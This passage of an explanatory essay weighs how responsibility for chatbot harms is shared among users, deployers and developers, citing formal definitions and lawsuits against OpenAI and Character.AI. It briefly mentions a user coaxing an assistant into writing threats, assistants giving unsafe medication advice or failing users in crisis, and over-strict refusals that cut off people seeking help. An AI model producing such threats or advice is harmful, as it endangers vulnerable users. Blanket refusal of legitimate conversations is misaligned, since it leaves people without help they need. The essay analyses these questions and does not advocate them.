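Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and each agent's alternatives out of their definitions, though they consider both necessary for moral judgements. The definitions are also hard to apply to a real model. Zhang and colleagues note that formal accounts of responsibility have mostly dealt with small problems with few possible outcomes, whereas training involves a long sequence of updates to a huge number of weights.

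### The user, the deployer and the developer

Users choose what to ask and often know things that nobody else does. An adult who coaxes an assistant into writing threats and then sends them to a neighbour is clearly responsible for the threats. OpenAI makes a related argument about a shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument for holding users responsible is much weaker when the user is a child or a person in crisis, who may not understand how the assistant will affect them. Terms of service don't fix that, because a company that expects people in distress to use its product can also expect some of them to break a rule against discussing their distress.

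Deployers choose the audience, write the persona instructions and decide whether to add filters or age limits. They may also see warning signs in their own users' conversations. But a deployer that builds on another company's model can't inspect the training, and an unannounced update may invalidate its tests. Responsibility can also extend beyond the deployer. In a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, the judge allowed claims against Google to proceed. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, the judge found they had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. The ruling did not decide whether those allegations were true. In the Raine case, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, so it can't shift responsibility from one role to the other.

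The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it chose the training, can run the most informative tests and can change the model for everyone at once. The epilepsy patient's family makes a version of this argument, International Business Times UK reports. They point out that under OpenAI's Model Spec, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. In their view, OpenAI knew how to build a firm safeguard and chose not to build one for medication. Their argument is about what the company could have done instead, which the formal definitions leave out.

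The developer's best reply is that it can't foresee what each of hundreds of millions of users will do, and that stricter refusals can also do harm. An assistant that ends every conversation about suicide may cut off people who find it easier to talk to an assistant than to a person. This reply is stronger when the company had no warning about a particular user. Infobae reports that the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case say that OpenAI's safety system had flagged the account and that two employees recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Even without such a warning, a developer can predict that some users will be in crisis and test how the model answers them before release.
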